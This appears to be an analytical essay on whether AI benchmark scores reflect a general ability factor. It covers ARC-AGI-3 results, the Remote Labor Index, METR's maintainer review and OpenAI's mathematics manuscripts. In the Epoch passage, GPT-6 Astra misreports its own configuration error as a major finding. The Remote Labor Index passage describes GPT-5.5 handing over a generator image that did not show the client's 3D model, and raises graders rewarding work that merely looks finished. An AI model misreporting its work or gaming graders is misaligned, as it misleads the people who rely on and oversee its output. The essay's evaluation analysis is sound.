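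Training on a wider range of tasks seems to help models with tasks they weren't trained on. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on broad sets of visual tasks improved performance in other categories, while training on narrow sets harmed it. *CrossEnv* (2026) found that agents trained on tasks spanning several environments also improved on new combinations of those environments, and that two of its three models also improved on workflows longer than any in training.

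*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found something similar in pre-training. Models became specialized when their training text was chosen to resemble one benchmark. For example, targeting the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande raised scores on another language test but lowered them on MMLU. Text chosen to resemble many different benchmarks eventually improved scores on benchmarks that weren't used to choose it.

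This makes the contingent explanation harder to separate from the deep one. Developers may well train for dozens of benchmarks at once, as the contingent explanation supposes. If such varied training also improves performance on tasks they didn't train for, the result is partly a general ability, even if each piece of training was narrow.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

Reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training split, as Chen found, gives nearly the same test score as training on the test split itself. Chen measures the difference with the Oracle Performance Gap:

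gap = (score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split) / score after training on the test split

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
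| DeepScaler (harder mathematics) | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

The gap also stayed below 2% with a smaller Qwen model, a Llama model, another training algorithm and three more benchmarks. Chen infers that a good score on withheld problems no longer distinguishes general skill from skill at the kind of problem in one benchmark.

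A gap near zero doesn't by itself show that the skill is narrow, because a model that had learned mathematics in general would also gain nothing from training on the test. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor way to memorize answers, since the model gets feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, produced gaps of 5% to 36%. But it usually left the models worse than before, even when they trained on the test answers, so these gaps are hard to compare directly with those from reinforcement learning.

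The HeadQA result looks more like task preparation. Training on a tenth of the training split raised the score by 20.7 points to 72.94%, compared with a gain of 23 points from the whole split. The model probably learned how to use what it already knew on this kind of question, as Wang and Heckel's models apparently did with hospital cases, since so few questions seem unlikely to have taught it that much medicine.

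Chen's stress tests are more direct evidence about how narrow the gains from training are. In one, Chen trained models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25, 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points over its untrained version on the first four sets and lost 2.5 points on the fifth. The 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the first set to a loss of 3.75 on the fifth. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so it's not clear that training did any harm. The steady decline in both models is stronger evidence that what they learned carried over less as the problems became less like the training problems.

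Another test changed the rules of mathematics. One problem gave a new rule for counting a number's divisors: add one to each exponent in its prime factorization, then add the results. (The real rule multiplies them.) Since 12 is 2² × 3, the new rule gives 3 + 2 = 5, but the model multiplied as usual and answered 6. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on problems with changed rules, and the smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

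This failure matters for any claim that the models reason flexibly. But Chen doesn't report how the untrained models did on the altered problems, and they may ignore unusual rules just as often, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the failure. A human check of 50 altered problems found that about one in twenty was unsolvable as written, which is far too few to explain the drop.

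The test of difficulty is the weakest of the three. Chen trained separate models on five levels of problem difficulty. On new problems, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest level scored 52.5%, against 50% for the one trained on the easiest, a difference of about one problem in 40. The smaller model showed a clearer benefit, with 47.5% against 32.5%. On the hardest level itself, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 64% and 52%, but the first had trained on those problems.

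### What would show that training raised the general factor

A factor model gives a fairly precise prediction. With scores measured in standard deviations across models, a model's score on benchmark *b* is

*z*ᵦ = *λ*ᵦ*g* + *s*ᵦ

where *g* is the model's position on the general factor, *λ*ᵦ is the benchmark's loading and *s*ᵦ is everything else. Suppose training in one environment raises *g* by 0.5. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 should then rise by 0.45 standard deviations, and one with a loading of 0.6 by 0.30. The gains should follow the loadings, even on benchmarks that look nothing like the training environment. If training improved only a narrow skill, the gains would instead follow resemblance to that environment and vanish on dissimilar benchmarks.

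To test this prediction, researchers would need to choose a wide set of benchmarks in advance, including mathematics, science, knowledge, coding and work with tools. They would also need several starting models, and control versions given the same amount of training in other environments, because any extra training might teach a model to answer in the expected format. The experiment would show whether the training had taught more than a narrow skill, but it might not show whether there is a single underlying ability, because Thomson's overlapping elements could also produce broad gains.

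No published study seems to have done all this. Corecraft's outside benchmarks all involve tools, and Liu and colleagues found losses. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) comes closest in the range of its tests. It used reinforcement learning in one environment for building applications, then tested code editing, instruction following, long documents, factual knowledge and competition mathematics. Scores stayed about the same or improved modestly. This is some evidence that training on one kind of task needn't reduce performance on others. But stable scores don't show a rise in the general factor, and the study didn't compare the gains with factor loadings.

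Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,464 models, each for a single benchmark. Testing each model on the other 23 benchmarks could supply part of the answer by showing how far the gains spread and whether they follow the factor loadings. This would take 33,672 more tests but no further training. However, the results would cover only light supervised training of small models, while the dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning in large ones.

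## ARC-AGI-3 and other tests outside the usual set

Outsiders can rarely run training experiments on the leading commercial models. Burnham suggested an easier test, which requires only an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. If one ability drives every score, models should rank on such a benchmark much as they do elsewhere. If scores instead depend on developers working on each skill separately, the ranking should be close to random. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on AI reasoning, released a benchmark that came close to meeting Burnham's condition.

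### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees the resulting grid. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to make the games new to everyone. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

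The ARC-AGI-3 game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols move. It checked its predictions against what happened on the grid.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system built to play the games, says that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. People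 solved every game, but the baseline leaves out players who gave up on a level, so an average person would probably score below 100%.

### What the March scores revealed

Every leading model the foundation tested at launch scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Two later models from different laboratories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. The foundation studied 160 of their runs and traced the failures to three kinds of error (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*).

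The models shared a large weakness that the strong correlations among existing benchmarks couldn't reveal, because a correlation ignores the level of the scores. Adding ARC-AGI-3 to a factor analysis in March wouldn't have revealed it either, since the differences between scores of 0.1% and 0.5% are mostly luck. For the same reason, nobody could run Burnham's test on the March scores.

It is less clear what the weakness was, but part of it may have been in reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the generation of models that had scored below 1%, beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. Five games is a small sample, and the researchers have an interest in promoting their own benchmark, which contains 70 text games with unstated rules and goals. Results on that benchmark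 suggest that working out hidden rules was also hard for the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games, but beat 69 when the researchers told it the rules.

Memory was also part of the problem. The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, so it loses its reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding open problem in mathematics and still do badly at puzzle games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model's scores tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

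### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation now reports two scores for some models, one from the standard setup and one from an adapted one that uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. The November scores on the standard setup come from two posts by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
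|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The setup affected the model's score more than reasoning effort did. Across six effort settings, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one.

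Even the summer's models could reach such scores with enough help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 99% on the 25 public games. They retried games that went badly with the first model using the other, and counted the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with another scaffold. Neither team changed the models. Anyone building a scaffold had access to the public games, so these results are weaker evidence than scores on the foundation's 55 semi-private games. They still make it hard to say that the models lacked the ability altogether.

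Only the standard setup holds the scaffold fixed, so the rise in scores on it from 0.5% to 79% is the best measure of how much the models themselves improved. Whether that rise supports a general factor depends on whether it came from a general gain or from training on games like those in the test.

### A general gain, or work aimed at the test

Given the history of the series, developers could plausibly train models specifically for ARC-AGI-3. In its technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation concludes that leading models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on a dense sample of tasks like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those benchmarks represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for green and magenta while solving one task, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer could generate millions of such tasks, keep the answers that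 pass a check, and train on them. Developers could do the same with games like those in ARC-AGI-3, even if the official games stay private.

Systems built for the test can also score well without being among the strongest general models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry from an earlier stage that ran on Gemma-4-31B, a model small enough to host locally. The winning score is close to what GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the competition uses a different set of private games. Their closeness doesn't imply that the Tufa Labs system is as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra at everything else.

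Epoch AI's index provides a rough check on how quickly the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose. The best models gain about 14 points a year on the index, or about 6 points between the test's launch in late March and GPT-6 Astra's release in early September. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose with the index as steeply as scores on the original ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a 6-point gain would have lifted the best score from 0.5% to about 2%. Reaching 62.7% would take a slope of about 0.9, more than four times as steep.

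The sudden rise in scores could mean that developers worked on this kind of game, but the scoring rule also makes such a rise likely. The quadratic penalty keeps scores low until a model plays nearly as efficiently as people, and a model that gets stuck on one level earns nothing for the levels after it. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra may also have been a larger step than usual, as ARC Prize believes.

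The closest thing to Burnham's test is a comparison of scores across models. Nobody seems to have published one between ARC-AGI-3 and a capability index, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for 19 models on both ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles. The rank correlation between the two is 0.89. Some of that comes from mixing setups, because the page lists the adapted score for several of the strongest models. Among the 13 models below 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the correlation is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Models that are better at the older puzzles therefore tend to be better at the new games, but both benchmarks come from the same designers, and ARC-AGI-2 is far from a comprehensive measure of capability.

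The scores are much less predictable than the ranks. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% and 30.2%. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

Release date explains rather little of the variation in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Models released between late September and early November scored anywhere from 0.17% (Mercury 3 Preview) to 97.5% (Gemini 4 Argon). Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days apart, and they scored 72.4% and 2.8%. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic gave both models the same preparation. If it did, the smaller one barely benefited, which would suggest that playing the games well takes some more general capability.

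*DiG-bench* comes closer to distinguishing between the two explanations, because its games also require a player to discover hidden rules but look nothing like those in ARC-AGI-3. Battleday and colleagues tested Prime Agent, a scaffold that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5. Its gains didn't carry over to the 20 hardest text games in DiG-bench, where Opus 5 did no better with the scaffold than without it. This isn't quite proof of overfitting, since the text games are short enough for a model to see the whole history at once, and a scaffold that mainly helps with grids and memory would have had little to add.

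Opus 5 had the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and it also did best of the models tested on the text games without a scaffold, beating 50 of the 70. A shared ability would produce this result, but one model leading two tests is weak evidence for it. The team finished its runs on 11 August, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Testing the autumn's models on the 49 text games that are still private would show how much of their improvement carries over, at least to other games.

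### Tests from psychology

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models, and used that finding to argue for a different kind of test. Its benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which figure completes a grid of patterns. In a spatial memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they should know are empty. In a card-sorting test, they infer the sorting rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect", and have to notice when the rule changes.

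Ten models took all three tests. Their average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, so the tests mostly followed the general dimension. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the standard average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2.

Both of those last figures, 0.09 and 0.87, are uncertain. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.7. Only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's was three times as high as any other. Without it, the 0.87 drops to about 0.65. Several models also scored close to chance. There were eight options for each answer, and two Grok models chose correctly 10% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49%, compared with about 81% for people.

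The gap between pictures and text is better supported because it appeared in all three tests. On the harder version of the spatial memory test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information. The best models matched or beat the small groups of people who took the text versions. People showed no such weakness with pictures, and on Raven's matrices they did far better with pictures than with text, where they averaged about 44%.

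This fits what happened when Battleday and colleagues turned ARC-AGI-3 games into text, as well as Burnham's second component, which separated visual benchmarks from most others. A general factor derived mainly from text benchmarks can predict how well a model reasons about text but still be a poor guide to what it can do with images.

### Creativity

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks from 67 existing datasets and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation across six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. Creative work is a good place to look for an exception to the general factor because it has no single right answer for an automatic grader to check.

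The researchers then removed the effect of a reasoning test, in which models complete analogies between strings of letters from scrambled alphabets. The factor's share fell only to 76.8%, and they conclude that creativity is related to reasoning but separable from it. But by the formula used earlier for model size, this fall means that letter-string scores explained only about a fifth of the variation in each area, so removing their effect was a mild test. The creativity scores were more closely tied to a general index from Artificial Analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Removing the effect of that index would probably lower the factor's share to around 70%, so a creativity factor should still remain. That factor might reflect skill at creative tasks or just a style that graders like.

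Language models graded 24 of the datasets, and their ratings can differ from people's. In one collection of short stories, human raters liked GPT-4's stories and people's stories equally, while a GPT-based grader rated GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Grading by models doesn't explain the whole factor, because the factor still accounted for 73.6% of the variation when Beaty and colleagues used only datasets scored by formula.

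The 81.5% isn't comparable with shares found across single benchmarks, because each of the six area scores averages several datasets, which cancels much of what is peculiar to any one of them. The researchers also gave five single tasks to both people and models, and scores on these tasks were far less correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of consistency, was 0.64 for the 80 models and 0.42 for the 201 people. With five tasks, those values correspond to average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13.

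Rankings on the five tasks also differed considerably from those on the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.56, so a customer looking for a creative model would have found quite different models at the top of each list. Ministral 8B moved from 69th of 80 to third, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last.

### People and models on one scale

The four-axis version of Epoch AI's index included people, whose strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse of many models'. A skilled generalist answers 22% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing, but beats many models on abstract puzzles. A single scale could not fit these results, because the index's formula gives whoever has higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark.

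The analysts could fit a single scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. With four axes, they could keep them. On the axis for scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 scored above all nine groups of people, including committees of experts. The analysts attribute this more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science. On the axis for abstract puzzles, the best models scored level with skilled generalists and below experts.

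These placements are uncertain. In four of the ten runs, the method found a different solution, in which even the average person was ahead of the best models on puzzles. The data also stop in August 2026, just before GPT-6 scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

Including people in the table helps reveal models' blind spots. A test that every model fails but people can pass shows one of the largest differences in the table. But that difference is between people and models, so it doesn't count against a general factor among the models. They may all have the same unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses while some are better overall than others.

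### Which tests enter the set

The low scores in March were partly by design. The foundation wants its benchmarks to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it makes a new one when models close the old gap. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks as hard for AI and easy for humans. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two ordinary people had solved. Battleday and colleagues similarly chose games around the point where current models begin to fail, and someone had beaten each game on the first attempt. A benchmark made this way can prove that a weakness exists but can't show how common such weaknesses are, because designers don't report the game ideas they dropped when models played them well.

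Failures are also more newsworthy than another benchmark on which the strongest models come first. People will overestimate how often models do poorly outside the usual tests if they follow only the striking cases, and underestimate it if they look only at capability indices.

Other tests fall out of use because models score too high on them. Ten models in ARC Prize's results have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer rank them. The four-axis index has an axis for older question-answering tests, but the newest models tested on the eight benchmarks that most clearly define that axis date from mid-2024 or earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, all the leading models scored near zero in March, and by November several scored above 97% in the adapted setup.

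Turnover in benchmarks may strengthen the general factor. A benchmark is most useful while only some models can do it, and the first to succeed usually come from the laboratories with the most money and the best models. During that period, its scores will tend to rank models in the same order as other benchmarks do, even if it tests an unrelated skill.

AGC-Bench is less exposed to this problem. It screened 3,101 papers, identified 497 benchmarks, and narrowed them down by subject, access to the data and ease of running them. None of these criteria concerned how well models performed, and the scores still followed one factor. However, ease of running also affected the factor analysis, which excluded the 11 datasets that require images or other media. The analysis therefore could not have detected the weakness with images that appeared in NeuroCognition.

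## Whether benchmark scores predict work outside benchmarks

Psychologists take the general factor in human test scores seriously partly because it predicts job performance. This is evidence of criterion validity, the degree to which a test score predicts an outcome that matters in its own right. Benchmark scores alone can't establish criterion validity for AI models, because the benchmarks may all miss the same skills needed for real work.

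Researchers disagree about how strongly general mental ability predicts job performance in humans. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51, which would mean ability accounts for about 26% of the variation in performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.31, or about 10%. They disagree mostly about how to correct for range restriction. The people an employer hires differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the measured correlation, so researchers adjust it upward.

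That adjustment can raise a correlation of 0.31 among employees to 0.51 among applicants, if the applicants' scores are spread about 1.8 times as widely. Sackett and colleagues argued that many of the earlier studies needed little adjustment, because they tested current employees, and employers had mostly not used the test to hire them. Critics reply that skipping the adjustment makes the estimate too low. In Sackett and colleagues' figures, measures closer to the job predicted performance somewhat better than general ability did, with correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge.

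### What an equivalent study would need

For AI models, the equivalent would be a correlation between a capability index and how often people accept the models' work. The models would have to be released around the same time, or release date alone could produce the correlation. The index also couldn't be calculated from that same work. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

A high correlation between index scores and performance on real work would show that the index ranks models correctly for that work. It wouldn't show that high-scoring models are useful, because an index could rank ten models perfectly even if none were good enough to use. It also wouldn't show whether models improve in fields they weren't trained for, unless the work came from such fields. Sutskever's complaint was about usefulness and work in those fields, not about the ranking.

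### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring accepted work. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, paid freelancers for samples of their past work and found most of their projects this way, through Upwork. They kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

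Three human evaluators compare a model's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The Remote Labor Index is still a benchmark, but it has no automatic grader, so a developer can't simply turn it into a reinforcement learning environment, and all but ten of its projects are private. It shares some limits with other benchmarks. Every brief contains enough information to complete the project, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what the client wants. The index also excludes work that involves dealing with clients, belonging to a team, or waiting to see results. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, lists the benchmark as "Not enough info".

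The table combines the launch results, later results from Scale AI's public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and November scores that *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes from Anthropic's published comparisons. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| Results from | Model | Share of projects accepted | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
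| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

At launch, many failures were basic. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the models' submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

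Part of the later rise comes from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the model's work, and the model revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests. Nobody has reported how the older models would do under the same conditions.

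### Whether the ranking follows the capability index

The launch scores are too close together to rank the models. Manus, an agent product, completed only four more projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its score of 2.5% has a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%. Gemini 3 Pro later completed three projects, one fewer than the older GPT-5, but that difference is also too small to rank them.

The autumn scores are more informative, and they agree with the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share first place on the index and that their Remote Labor Index scores differ by one project. Hinchcliffe puts Fable 5.2 at about 174 on the Epoch index and GPT-6 Astra at about 169, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Fable 5.2 completed twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra.

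The sizes of the gaps also fit. Take a logistic curve like those behind the index, with a difficulty of 176.3 and a slope of 0.155, on a scale where GPT-5 is at 150. It predicts that clients would accept 1.7% of GPT-5's projects, 24% of GPT-6 Astra's and 41% of Fable 5.2's. The actual figures are 1.7%, 20.8% and 41.3%. Steady progress on the index would therefore produce the rise from almost nothing to two-fifths in about a year, without a sudden change in the models.

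But this curve has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only three models, and the testing conditions changed between the first model and the other two. The two measures also aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI's index now includes the Remote Labor Index. A larger problem is that GPT-5 came out about a year before the others, so it would rank last on almost any benchmark. Among models of similar age, the evidence is one near-tie and one clear lead.

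Models fail more often at software tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizons rely on this pattern. The Center for AI Safety did not find it across the freelance projects. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A measure based on the length of software tasks would be a poor guide to which freelance projects a model can complete.

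### Correct rankings with the wrong level

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge's strictness until the judge accepted about as much work from four earlier entries as people had, roughly 3%. On newer models, the judge accepted far more work than people did, with 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects compared with 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's compared with 8.3%. Yet its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking.

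For one project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and a good-looking picture that came from an image generator and didn't show the model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. If developers train models with graders that miss such mismatches, the models can learn to produce work that looks finished, and their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

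Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and running a pilot experiment (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Evaluators scored the results against the standards Epoch AI uses for its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They were also close on the index, where Lee puts them at 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

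A model can meet 65% of requirements and still rarely complete a whole task. If a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with a probability of 0.65, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it needs a probability of about 0.93 for each. In practice, failures tend to occur together and some requirements matter more than others, but the same problem arises in any work that one serious mistake can spoil. Scores that give partial credit can rise for a long time before anyone accepts the work, and then acceptance can rise quickly.

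In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly reported these failures as a major finding about the models. Hong and colleagues saw better results on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

Their sample is small, with 11 tasks and six models, and the choice of tasks lowers the results. They dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. A later round, in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, included the two models then at the top of the index, and neither met the standard for employees.

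### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a more direct comparison between a benchmark's automatic grader and the people who would use the work. SWE-bench Verified requires only that a fix pass automatic tests, but in an open-source project, a maintainer also has to accept it. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of these two standards, following an earlier one of 18 tasks and one model.

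METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The comparison covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 265 fixes that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

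| Measure, averaged over five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Fix passes the automatic tests | about 56% |
| Maintainer would accept the fix | about 21% |
| Maintainer would accept the fix, adjusted | about 31% |

Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Some rejections were for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the fix broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. Those failures resemble the one in Sutskever's anecdote, and the benchmark counted them as successes.

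Models that passed more tests also didn't always write more acceptable code. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but maintainers found GPT-5's code quality considerably worse than that of the Claude models. A project couldn't have used such close scores to predict which model would cause its maintainers less trouble.

The gap doesn't establish a limit on what the models could do, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would revise the code after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But it also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the models' work look better than it was. An automatic grader can also be too strict, because tests written for one particular fix may reject other correct ones, as OpenAI points out. That seems to have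 been rare here, since maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of them.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers had improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. If this held up, it would mean that benchmark progress increasingly overstates real progress. But the margin of error includes zero, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR kept only the models that led the field at release. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison can't show how large the gap is for models of late 2026.

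### Open problems in mathematics

Models have produced new mathematical results that people wanted. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it.

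OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that it fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI supplied a complete proof for 42% of the results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

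The model could not have been trained on the answers to these math problems, because no answers existed. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so an elaborate scaffold can't explain those results. Results like these would be very hard to explain if training on mathematics tasks had taught models only to do well on mathematics tests. In mathematics, at least, the skill behind the scores extends to the work that mathematicians do.

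A 9% success rate matters much less in mathematics than it would in office work. Lean makes it possible to check a proof with little effort, and a mathematician can use a checked proof even if the model failed on the other problems. On Epoch AI's tasks, a person has to read everything to find out which third is wrong. A model with a 9% success rate can therefore be extremely useful in mathematics, while one that meets 65% of the requirements in office work still leaves most of the responsibility with a person. No capability index takes this difference into account.

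The release provides little evidence about whether an index ranks models correctly, since it covers one unreleased model, and no other model has attempted the same 4,000 problems under the same conditions. It also can't show that skills carry over to fields a model wasn't trained in, because mathematics is among the easiest subjects to train for. A program can check a final answer or a Lean proof.

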